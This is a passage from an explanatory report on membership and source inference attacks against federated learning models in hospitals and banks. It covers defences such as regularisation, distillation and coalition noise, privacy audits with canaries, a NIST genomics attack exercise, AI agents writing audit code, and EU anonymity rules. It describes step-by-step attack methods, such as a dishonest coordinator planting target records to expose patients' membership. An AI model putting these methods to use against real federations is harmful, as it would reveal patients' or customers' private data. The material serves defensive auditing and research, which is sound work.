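Later papers largely accept that secure aggregation is not enough on its own. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee the privacy of the final model. *FPLIER* (2026), which presents a federated method for analysing biological pathways, says that secure aggregation limits inference but does not eliminate it. The method still relies on secure aggregation without differential privacy, and its developers ran experiments to look for settings that seemed safe enough.

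### Colluders and dishonest coordinators

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a coordinator colluding with fewer than t participants learns nothing beyond the colluding participants' own updates and the total of everyone else's. In a federation of three hospitals, however, if two collude, that total is the third hospital's update, as in the earlier example of Essen and Leipzig.

Even without collusion, totals from several rounds can reveal something about one participant. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that an observer who follows the rules can often link confidential information to a particular participant. Such leaks can arise when the participants change between rounds. If the model improves on a rare cancer only in rounds that include one specialist centre, the relevant records probably came from that centre's patients.

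*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) showed that a dishonest coordinator can get around secure aggregation by interfering with the training, however many participants there are and even if the cryptography is perfect. Participants should therefore compare the models they receive before each round, as suggested earlier, through a channel that the coordinator does not control. They should also exchange identity keys when they sign the contract, so that the coordinator cannot invent participants whose updates it already knows.

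Secure aggregation gives no protection against fellow participants and outsiders, because they see the combined model with or without it. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on hospital records, a passive participant inferred membership nearly as well as a coordinator that saw every update. Limiting what the combined model reveals requires other measures, such as the shared noise described earlier.

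## Limiting memorisation, outputs and access

Secure aggregation does not reduce what the combined model reveals about its training data. Participants can reduce this by changing how they train the model, and whoever releases it can restrict what outsiders get from it. These measures lack the formal guarantee of differential privacy, but most require little extra computation, and developers already use several of them to make models more accurate.

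### Stopping before the model memorises

Early stopping means ending training once the model stops improving on held-out records. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, saved an image model at six points in its training and ran LiRA on each version. At the false-positive rate used, 0.1%, flagging records at random would find 0.1% of members.

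| Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 75.9% | 67.4% | 0.1% |
| 86.0% | 68.3% | 0.16% |
| 93.6% | 72.3% | 4.6% |
| 97.4% | 73.2% | 8.3% |
| 99.8% | 75.7% | 14.6% |
| 100% | 76.8% | 18.3% |

The second version leaked almost nothing, but accuracy on new photographs was still rising, so a developer following the usual rule would have kept training. Stopping there would have left accuracy 8.5 points lower.

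*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) tested early stopping on two datasets. On photographs, it left the attack's AUC at 0.60, because the model already classified 99.97% of its training photographs correctly when it stopped. On shopping records, the AUC fell from 0.57 to 0.55, accuracy rose by two points and training took a sixth of the time. Early stopping is therefore worth using, but a federation that wants much privacy from it has to stop while the model is still improving. It also helps against insiders, because they never receive the later, more revealing versions of the model.

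### Regularisation and altered copies

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting the peculiarities of single records. One form, *weight decay*, adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss:

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

A larger λ strengthens the penalty. Another form of regularisation, *dropout*, switches off a random share of the model's internal units at each training step, so the model can't rely on a few of them to recognise a record. *Data augmentation* also limits memorisation by randomly cropping, mirroring or recolouring each training image, so the model seldom trains on the same version twice.

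Augmentation gave the most striking result in Rahmani and colleagues' experiments. Combining several kinds cut the share of members that LiRA identified from 19.6% to 0.18% and raised accuracy on new photographs from 77% to 89%. The 0.18% figure may be optimistic, because LiRA still identified 2.7% of members in Jebreel and Sánchez's similar experiment.

Payment records have no obvious equivalent of image cropping, so banks depend more on weight decay and dropout. Jebreel and Sánchez doubled the weight decay and applied 50% dropout to a model trained on shopping records. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members the attack identified fell from 4.5% to 0.8%, while the model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 31% of the records flagged as members would have been actual members before the change, and about 8% after it.

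These measures protect outliers least. Khalil and colleagues found that the photographs still most exposed in their best regularised model were unusual for their class, such as a cat behind a red net. Patients with rare records are similarly exposed. In the same study, regularisation lowered the attack's AUC only from 0.60 to 0.56, as measured with simple loss and entropy thresholds, which are weak tests but common in studies of such defences.

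Some training techniques increase leakage or barely change it. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly uncertain answers, raised the attack's AUC on photographs from 0.60 to 0.67. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested a wide range of weight decay while fine-tuning language models with LoRA, and the best attack's AUC changed by less than 0.01. A hospital that adapts a language model to its clinical notes should not rely on weight decay for privacy.

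### Fewer local passes and fewer parameters

Hu and colleagues found that more local passes per round make source inference easier. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) tested this for attacks that look for a particular person's data. On artificial data, an attack based on average loss was right 40% of the time with 5 local passes, 54% with 10 and 78% with 15. A stronger attack from the same paper was right more than 90% of the time regardless of the number of passes, so using fewer passes hinders only some attackers.

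Fewer local passes per round usually mean more rounds, and so more communication, but they need not reduce accuracy. In a simulated genomics federation with light differential privacy, *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports 83–85% accuracy with one or five passes per round and 79.8% with 20. However, a coordinator can more easily detect one record's gradient in an update made in few steps, so a federation that cuts local passes should also use secure aggregation.

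Pruning removes parameters or features that the model can do without, leaving it less room to memorise. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruning or restraining the features that reveal membership can make attacks less successful and even raise the model's accuracy. Sending only part of each update did not help when Bai and colleagues tested it for *United We Defend*. One version of the FedMIA attack found 12% of members from full updates and 20% from partial ones, although results varied widely between runs.

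### Distillation through public data

Participants can also avoid exchanging parameters. In federated distillation, each participant trains its own model and runs it on a shared public dataset. The coordinator averages the predictions, and each participant then trains its model to match the averages. No participant receives a model trained directly on another's records.

The coordinator still sees each participant's predictions. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, describe how it can use them:

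1. The coordinator, which chooses the public data for each round, slips the target record in among them.
2. Every participant returns its prediction for that record.
3. The coordinator compares the suspected participant's confidence with that of participants whose data have a similar mix of classes. If there are too few of these, it trains models to imitate the suspect's predictions on other public records and uses those instead.
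4. It flags the record if the suspect is unusually confident.

In one test, this kind of attack found 8.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when participants made two local passes per round, and 15.4% when they made six. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) strengthens a similar attack by also using predictions from earlier rounds.

The coordinator can also estimate the mix of diagnoses at a hospital by averaging the predictions of the hospital's model over a balanced public sample, because a model trained mostly on melanomas tends to predict melanoma even on other images. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests on photographs, the largest error in the estimated class shares averaged 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guesses.

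Participants could stop anyone from inserting target records by fixing the public dataset before training, but they would still reveal their mix of classes. Banks have a more basic problem because they lack a large public collection of payments to use for distillation.

### A coalition of participants

In *United We Defend*, Bai and colleagues propose that some or all participants form a coalition to defend against attackers who follow a record over many rounds. Coalition members train on each record less often, and one of them, chosen at random, acts as organiser.

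1. In each round, the organiser assigns every member a few classes, with as little overlap as possible, so that the coalition as a whole still covers them all. Members train only on their records from those classes. The number of classes per member shrinks as training goes on, for example from 50 out of 100 to 20.
2. From about the tenth round, each member brings back some of the records it left out, favouring those that have recently improved the model most. It penalises overconfident predictions on these records, because they are often outliers.
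3. Members add noise to the last layers of their models before sending them. The organiser chooses the noise so that its weighted sum over the coalition is zero:

Σₖ wₖδₖ = 0

Here wₖ is member k's weight in the average and δₖ is its noise. In the colorectal cancer example, Cologne and Essen have equal weights, so Cologne could add 0.30 to its update and Essen subtract 0.30. The coordinator would see +0.50 and −0.18 instead of +0.20 and +0.12, but their weighted sum would still be +0.08.

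The main experiment had ten participants training on photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the share of members that four of the seven attacks found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | No defence | Two participants defend | Five participants defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedMIA-II | 12.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| SeqMIA | 10.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Loss over all rounds | 10.5% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
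| FTA-C | 2.2% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

Accuracy, initially 46%, fell by one point with two defenders and by three points with five. Training took about 1.4 times as long on average across three datasets, and the extra messages were negligible. Most of the protection against FedMIA came from the first step, which on its own cut the attack's success to 0.14% but lowered accuracy by four points.

The results are good for a method that adds so little overhead, but the defence did not weaken FTA-C, an attack that tracks how fast the model's loss or confidence changes. A coordinator that knows who belongs to the coalition can also cancel the noise by adding up the participants' models. Against this combined model, FedMIA's AUC was 0.68 without the defence and 0.56 with it, but the share of training records it identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 1.5% to more than 5%. Bai and colleagues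 call the defence robust to such attacks, which is fair for the average record but not for the most exposed ones.

Another weakness of the noise is that, as the paper describes it, each member adds the same number to all the chosen parameters in a round. A coordinator that knows the method could try to estimate that number and subtract it. Secure aggregation uses a different mask for every parameter and hides updates far better.

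The experiments covered only image classification and assumed that every coalition member was honest. The method might suit hospitals that classify many kinds of tissue. A fraud model has only two classes, so splitting them would leave a bank training on only frauds or only ordinary payments for a whole round.

Participants sometimes split into groups with similar data, each training its own model, which raises the risk of membership inference. In *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025) simulated 200 participants, a tenth of them from a minority group. An attack was right 81% of the time on the minority's records and 51.5% of the time on the majority's. They propose that the coordinator attack each group's model and publish the results, so that participants can weigh privacy against accuracy when choosing a group.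 Publishing the results doesn't make any of the models safer, but a small specialist clinic could use them to choose a larger group.

### Labels, rounded scores and query limits

The operator of the finished model can return less detail, for example by rounding probabilities. Rounding hides small differences, such as 97% versus 99%, but does little to protect the unusual patient in the earlier LiRA example. Models trained with that patient's record give the diagnosis a probability of about 98%, while models trained without it give about 73%. Rounded to the nearest 10%, these become 100% and 70%.

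Returning only the predicted label removes the scores, but an attacker can still measure how firmly the model holds to its answer. *AdaMixup* (2025) sets out the test, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues introduced. The attacker makes N slightly altered copies of the record, x′₁ to x′_N, and counts how many keep the correct label y:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{ŷ(x′ᵢ) = y}

The term in the sum is 1 if the model's label ŷ for that copy is correct and 0 otherwise. Training tends to move the boundary between diagnoses away from the training records, so their copies keep the correct label more often. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the test to graphs, which banks may use to store accounts and transfers.

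The same test defeats *MemGuard*, a defence that adds misleading noise to the scores, whenever the noise leaves the label unchanged. Large language models are harder to attack but still vulnerable. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier label-only tests did about as well as guessing against pre-trained models, then introduced a stronger one that performs comparably to some tests that use scores.

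Limiting queries makes label-only tests harder. Suppose 96% of a record's altered copies keep their label if the record was in training and 90% if it was not. With ten copies, chance typically moves the share by six to nine points, so the attacker learns almost nothing. With a thousand copies, chance moves it by less than one point. Limits do much less against tests that use scores, which may need only one query. Returning only labels and limiting queries therefore work best together, provided the operator can stop one person from opening several accounts.

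The operator can enforce such limits by keeping the model in a controlled environment, where approved users submit queries and the operator logs them. This also prevents outsiders from copying the parameters. However, a hospital using the model from outside has to send its new patients' records to the operator, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

None of this affects a participant in ordinary federated averaging. The participant has the model's parameters, so it can compute exact scores for any record, as often as it likes and without anyone noticing. It can do the same with the model from any past round it has saved.

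### When a bank has to explain a decision

Lenders and fraud teams can't always keep the model's reasoning to themselves. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons. Banks often derive reasons from *feature attributions*, numbers that divide a prediction among the facts that produced it. The best-known kind, SHAP values, add up to the model's score:

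f(x) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ

φ₀ is the average score and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. Suppose the average is −1.0, and a payment gets +2.0 for its amount, +1.5 for a new device and +1.0 for a foreign merchant. The total is 3.5, which for a model that works in log-odds means a 97% probability of fraud. Anyone who receives the full list and knows the average can therefore recover the exact score, even if the bank publishes only a label.

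Attribution patterns can also leak membership. *DeepLeak* (2026) explains that small changes to a record barely move a confident prediction, so its attributions tend to be small and vary little. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) looks instead for attributions concentrated on a few features, a possible sign that the model has memorised the record. More faithful explanations tend to leak more, according to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so here too a bank may have to choose between faithful explanations and privacy.

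In the master's dissertation *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) tested a defence on card payments divided among three simulated banks. They computed SHAP values for a federated XGBoost model, scaled down any attribution vector with a norm above 0.8, and added random noise. An attacker then used the attributions to try to identify which records had been in the training data.

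| Model | Attack accuracy | Top ten features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled data | 61.7% | 10 |
| Federated | 51.6% | 10 |
| Federated, with noise on the attributions | 49.8% | 8 |

The pooled model clearly leaked, though the researchers had deliberately let it overfit. The test used 1,200 records, so chance alone typically moves the accuracy by about 1.4 points, and neither federated result differs reliably from guessing. Because the experiment found no clear leak from the federated model even without noise, it can't show that the noise protected that model. The attacker also didn't try to adapt to the noise.

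The stated ε of 1.2 is too low as well. The noise is scaled to the maximum length of 0.8, but this type of noise must be scaled to the total change across all 40 attributions, which can reach 2 × 0.8 × √40, or about 10. That gives an ε of about 15 for one explanation, and each further explanation adds to it. The predictions have no added noise, so an attacker can ignore the explanations and test the scores.

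In the dissertation, adding the same amount of noise to the trees themselves made the fraud model no better than guessing, so it matters where the noise is added. A simpler precaution is to give customers the few main reasons in words and keep the full attributions for auditors.

### Which measure stops whom

The table assumes ordinary federated averaging, except in the distillation row. "Weakens" means that the measure makes attacks less successful on average but may leave unusual records exposed.

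| Measure | Outsider | Other participants | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Weakens, if early enough to cost accuracy | Same | Same |
| Regularisation and augmentation | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Fewer local passes | Little evidence | Little evidence | Weakens some attacks |
| Pruning the model | May weaken | May weaken | May weaken |
| Distillation through public data | Little evidence | Withholds the others' parameters | Doesn't stop tests on each participant |
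| Coalition defence | Probably weakens | Weakens most attacks | Weakens most attacks, less so if it adds up the members' models |
| Labels or rounded scores | Weakens a little | No effect | No effect |
| Query limits | Weakens label-only tests | No effect | No effect |
| Controlled environment | Prevents copying and enforces limits | No effect | No effect |
| Brief explanations | Removes one source of leakage | No effect | No effect |

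## Testing a federation before its model is released

How well a protection works depends on the data and the model, so a hospital or bank can't learn from published results how much its own federation leaks. The participants have to find out by attacking the model themselves, which researchers call a *privacy audit*. They should do this before release, because anyone who copies a released model can keep attacking it for years.

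### The audit step by step

1. Choose the party to imitate from the federation's threat model, and give the tester exactly what that party sees.
2. Hold people out at random. Before training, toss a coin for each person in the audit and leave out all the records of those who get tails. If someone has records at two participating hospitals, both hospitals have to leave them out.
3. Choose whom to test. Take the most exposed people from each institution's own ranking, and add a random sample of everyone else to measure the average.
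4. Run the strongest suitable test. This is usually LiRA, adapted to whatever protection the model has. For tables, it is worth training reference models of several types, because Pêra and colleagues found that a different type from the target's can work better.
5. Report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, separately for the exposed people and the random sample. State how many members and non-members each figure rests on.

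The participants should also agree beforehand on which result would stop the release, since it will be harder to agree once the model is finished.

Holding out people's records for testing leaves less data to train the model, and the loss matters most for rare diseases. If the federation puts these records back after a good result and trains again, it releases a model that nobody has tested. Jebreel and Sánchez found that retraining can change which records a test flags.

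### How many non-members the test needs

Suppose a test raises no false alarms among n non-members. If its true false-positive rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence if that chance is at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 0.1%, n is about 3,000. Each false alarm raises the number.

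| False alarms | Non-members needed to claim a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

A clinic that holds out 100 patients and sees no false alarms can claim only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3%. A project with 10,000 patients that holds out 30% of them, as the Cancer AI Alliance does, has just enough to lower that limit to about 0.1%. These non-members have to be different people, because 3,000 scans from 300 patients provide much weaker evidence. A tester who tries several tests and keeps the best one also needs fresh non-members to check it.

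These numbers apply to a false-positive rate averaged over many people. Measuring the rate for one person takes about 3,000 models trained without that person's records, and measuring the true-positive rate takes more models trained with them. Training equal numbers of each would take 25 days for a small model that trains in six minutes. Testers therefore usually train a few dozen models and estimate each person's risk from fitted bell curves, as LiRA does.

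### Averages and planted records

Even a large test can miss a person whose membership the model always reveals. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence, a program that outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it is not. With 10,000 records in the evaluation, an attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the program looks private even though that person has no privacy.

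Real models have a milder form of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed photograph in 99.9% of the cases where that photograph was a member. Aerni and colleagues needed 20,000 models to measure this.

One proposed method needs less computation and uses planted records, or *canaries*, designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real record. An experiment with 64 models used 500 canaries, each planted in the training data of a random half of the models. This gave 16,000 tests on non-members, although repeated tests on the same 500 records are not fully independent.

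The true-positive rate depends heavily on which photographs are used as canaries. It would be about 4% with 500 ordinary photographs, and it was 63% with the 500 most exposed real ones. The results with 500 randomly mislabelled photographs closely matched those for the single most exposed photograph. A model can learn that a particular picture of a cat has the label "truck" only by memorising it, so its output shows clearly whether the picture was in the training data.

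For a hospital, the equivalent would be scans labeled with random wrong diagnoses. Nobody should treat patients with a model trained on those scans, so the hospital should include them only when training copies for the audit. To test the model it will release, the hospital can more safely use real exposed patients, tossing a coin to decide whose records to leave out of training.

### Audits that need one training run

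Repeating a federation's training 64 times means asking every participant to take part 64 times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, avoid this by testing many records within a single run:

1. The tester picks m records, real or planted, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The participants train the model once, on the included records and the rest of their data.
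3. The tester scores all m records, guesses "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and makes no guess about those in between.
4. The tester counts the correct guesses.

If the training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the chance that any guess is right is at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 73% when ε is 1. Suppose the tester makes 100 guesses and 90 are right. The underlying success rate is then at least 83.6% with 95% confidence, so ε must be at least ln(0.836/0.164), or about 1.6. A hospital that believed its ε was 1 has made a mistake in its noise or its accounting. An audit like this might have caught the missing factor in the DPFedBank proposal.

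The number of guesses limits what the audit can prove. A perfect score proves only that ε is at least 3.5 with 100 guesses, or at least 5.8 with 1,000.

In Steinke and colleagues' main experiment, a tester who saw every training step showed that ε was at least 1.8, against a theoretical limit of 4. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Some of the gap may come from the method itself. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method gives loose results even for a single addition of Gaussian noise, however carefully the tester tunes it. Canaries in the same run also interfere with one another, which makes them harder to detect. To address this, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, choose canaries that the model represents in unrelated ways.

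*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) accepts looser results to make it possible to audit large models. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a federation, as long as its members understand that a high figure proves a leak but a low one may only mean that the test was weak.

### Planting whole participants

Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) designed a one-run audit for federations of phones in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*. They add fake participants, each of which sends every update in its own fixed random direction. In a model with d parameters, the cosine between a random direction and an unrelated model has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.0005 for their model of 4.1 million parameters. A clearly larger cosine between a fake participant's direction and the trained model shows that the model has retained that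 participant's contribution.

The audit was tested on a model that predicts the next word in posts on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Adding 1,000 fake participants to the 341,000 real ones lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The table compares the theoretical ε with the audit's estimates.

| Theoretical ε | Estimate from every round | Estimate from the final model only |
|---|---|---|
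| No limit (clipping without noise) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

A participant sees the combined model in every round, so the middle column is closer to its situation, while the last column describes an outsider's. An audit of only the finished model could therefore badly understate what the other hospitals can infer. The figures are estimates rather than proven limits, and one of them exceeds the theoretical maximum.

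Each participant in this experiment took part in only one round. Hospitals normally take part in every round, and Andrew and colleagues found that their estimates rose sharply when fake participants took part more than once. A federation of three hospitals also can't accommodate a thousand fake ones. It would do better to plant records instead, and Andrew and colleagues say their method can be adapted for this. *CANIFE* (2022) describes another way to plant records. A participant uses public data to imitate the other participants, crafts a record that should stand out in a given round, and looks for its effect in the combined update.

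### Non-members from another period or site

If the non-members in a test come from a different period or site than the training records, a model can seem to leak even when it has memorised nothing. The test result may reflect a difference such as a new scanner rather than recognition of the training records.

This mistake has affected published research. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examined eight datasets that researchers had used to test attacks on large general-purpose models. On all eight, simple methods that didn't use the model separated members from non-members better than the best attacks did. A hospital can run the same check by training a classifier to tell members from non-members using the records alone. If the classifier's AUC is clearly above 0.5, the two groups differ and the hospital needs non-members that more closely resemble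 the members.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can establish a test's false-positive rate without properly sampled non-members. A federation can easily get them by randomly choosing records to exclude before training, but it can't do this for a model that has already been trained.

Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, offer a partial remedy for existing models. The tester first estimates π, the probability that a record is a member judging only by its contents. The tester then keeps each guess about that record with probability

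b = min(π, 1 − π) / max(π, 1 − π)

and discards it otherwise. The tester always keeps a guess when π is 50%, keeps a quarter of guesses when π is 80%, and keeps about one in a hundred when π is 99%. If π were 80% for every record, an audit with 3,000 records would be worth about as much as one with 750. If the contents completely reveal who is a member, no correction can rescue the audit.

The remedy also depends on a good estimate of π. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can disprove such an estimate but can't prove it correct. They recommend publishing the estimate so that others can challenge it.

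### Tests that are too weak

*Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes a typical quick audit. In its system, each hospital runs the first part of a model and passes on the intermediate results. The audit trains a logistic regression to tell members from non-members using those results, and reports one AUC. A high AUC would be a useful warning, but one near 0.5 would not show that the system is safe, because the attack is simple and this average measure could hide patients who are exposed.

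A test can also fail because it ignores how the defence works. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they found true-positive rates 2 to more than 50 times as high for suitable canaries as for ordinary photographs.

HAMP, one of the five defences, replaces the model's probabilities with random ones in the same order. Against HAMP, LiRA found only 2.1% of members, but an attack that used only the predicted labels for 18 altered copies of each photograph found almost three times as many. Another defence, which trains the released model only on synthetic images, looked like one of the safest on average, but LiRA found 72.2% of its mislabelled canaries.

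A third defence, SELENA, trains several models on different parts of the data, then teaches the final model about each record using only the models that never saw it. Against it, LiRA found 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, but 52.7% when the data could also contain a near-copy of each one. SELENA's developers thought near-copies unlikely, but they could be common in a hospital, where two scans of the same patient a few days apart can look almost identical.

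Aerni and colleagues also recommend comparing any new defence with DP-SGD tuned for accuracy. With an ε above 3,000, DP-SGD was as accurate as HAMP and leaked only a tenth as much about the canaries. An ε that high gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, and this attacker saw only the finished model, so a coordinator might learn more. Still, the result suggests that a federation whose model would be too inaccurate under a strict ε should try adding a little noise before it adopts an unproven alternative.

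### The NIST genomics exercise

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited outside teams to attack a genomic federation it had built for the purpose. Gustavo de Carvalho Bertoli, whose attack scored highest without noise and with light noise, describes the exercise in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*.

Four participants trained models to predict which of four colour categories a soybean plant's seed coat falls into, using 125,767 gene variants per plant. NIST used soybeans because they raise no privacy concerns. It divided the records into five parts, gave one to each participant and kept the fifth out of training. Each participant trained one model without noise, one with ε = 200 and one with ε = 10.

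The attacker acted as a dishonest coordinator that colluded with one participant and could query each participant's model. It had some records that might have been used in training and others that certainly had not. For each of 73 further records, it had to name the participant that had trained on it or answer that none had. Guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

Bertoli trained seven simple attacks on the models' outputs, then trained an eighth model to combine their scores with the loss on each record. The membership labels for training the eighth model came from the colluding participant's records. A more detailed test used only that participant's model, with 13 members and 103 non-members, and compared the combined attack with a simplified LiRA without reference models.

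| Measure | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 73 records | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Members found at up to 1% false positives, combined attack | 6 of 13 (46%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 0 of 13 |
| The same, simplified LiRA | 12 of 13 (92%) | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Members found at up to 3% false positives, combined attack | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 (38%) | 0 of 13 |
| The same, simplified LiRA | 13 of 13 | 1 of 13 (8%) | 0 of 13 |
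| Accuracy of the soybean model, in a separate simulation | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

The models without noise leaked heavily. The evidence at ε = 200 is weaker but still suggests a leak, because 38% is twelve points above guessing and, with 73 records, chance typically moves the score by about five points. Neither attack was stronger throughout, which is a good reason to run more than one in an audit. The simplified LiRA failed at ε = 200, but the full version might still succeed there.

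At ε = 10, the attacks found nothing, but the soybean model was close to useless, with accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing among four colours. Bertoli concludes that a federation like this one has to choose between a model that leaks and one that barely learns. This is fair for these data, which have far more variants than plants, but a hospital with tens of thousands of records and a good pretrained model has much better options.

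The small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack that found 4 of 13 members could have a true detection rate anywhere from 9% to 61%, and one that found none could have a rate of up to about 21%. One false alarm among 103 non-members is compatible with a true false-positive rate of 4.5%, so NIST's exercise can't show how the attacks perform at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The three columns also differ in ways other than noise. The private models used a different optimiser and type of normalisation, which could explain part of the fall from 53% to 38%. The attacked models trained for 100 passes over the data, which encourages memorisation, while the accuracy figures come from a simulation with 50 rounds of 1 to 20 passes each.

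### AI agents as auditors

Many hospitals have nobody who can write such tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write them. In June 2026, three AI models each audited six clinical prediction models three times, for a total of 54 audits. The clinical models predicted either breast cancer or death in intensive care. Each agent received a clinical model, patient data and a written description of four security tests, including one for membership inference, and had to write and run all the code itself.

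| AI model | Audits completed correctly | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

The two successful agents cost less than a dollar per audit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 25 minutes to audit all six models. GPT-4o usually failed by stopping before writing its report. It once made an arithmetic error that lowered a model's overall score from about 57 to 35, so someone should check an agent's calculations.

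The membership test was weak because it used only four shadow models and at most 200 non-members, and reported only average accuracy. Even with no false alarms, 200 non-members are too few to show that the false alarm rate is below about 1.5%. In Eniolade's reference results, the attack was right at most 52% of the time on any of the six models, but this average gives almost no information about the most exposed patients. The agents also followed detailed instructions, so the experiment shows that they can carry out an audit but not that they can design a good one.

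The effort of writing the code is therefore no longer a good reason to skip an audit. A hospital could give an agent a full description of LiRA, have it write the code, and repeat the test whenever the federation retrains its model. The main work would then be training the reference models, holding out records from enough comparable people, and having an expert check the design.

Agents save attackers the same labour. Someone with little programming skill could ask an agent to implement a published attack, so a federation shouldn't count on attackers lacking expertise. Attackers still need the target's record, and the strongest tests also require computing power and similar data.

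A hospital that uses an agent should check where the agent's output goes. If the agent runs on an outside company's servers and prints patient records while fixing its code, those records leave the hospital.

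## Judging whether the model is still personal data

An audit measures how well an attacker can identify members, but a hospital must also decide what the result means legally. If the updates or the finished model count as personal data, the participants need a legal ground for sharing them, and patients keep their legal rights over them. If the model is anonymous, data protection law does not apply to it, but still applies to the patients' records.

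### The test in the EU

Under the GDPR, information counts as personal data if it concerns a human being (a "natural person" in legal terms) whom someone has identified or could identify. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how this definition applies to AI. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

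1. Someone extracts personal data about that person from the model itself, even by statistical inference.
2. Someone obtains such data from the model's answers, deliberately or by accident.

The Board permits only an "insignificant" likelihood but gives no number. Regulators must consider every means that the institution or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They should look at how unusual the training records are, what else an attacker might know, and how much time and money it would take to find out more. They should also consider people who were never meant to have the model.

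The Board says membership inference may work in realistic scenarios and lists it among the attacks developers could test. It does not say outright that a successful membership test makes a model personal data. The argument that such a test does is strong for a model like SCORPIO, because confirming that a known person was in the training data reveals that person's cancer.

The argument that the model is personal data may hold even for a general hospital's model, where membership reveals only that someone visited the hospital. The GDPR covers any information about a person, even if it isn't sensitive. Training on a broader group therefore reduces the harm to patients, but it may not change the model's legal status.

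The test for anonymity applies to every person, so a low average AUC is poor evidence that a model passes it. A hospital needs results for its most exposed patients. The EDPB also warns that attack testing shows resistance only to the attacks tried. It counts regularisation in a model's favour, and especially techniques such as differential privacy. Limits on outputs count for less, because regulators should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could do. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

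An institution that claims its model is no longer personal data has to prove it. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the protections worked, it can find that the institution has breached its duty of accountability, even if nobody has attacked the model.

### Whether updates count

In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warn against assuming that the updates or the resulting model are anonymous. The institution responsible has to assess both case by case, and should assess the updates when it designs the system. Patients should also be told about any remaining risk.

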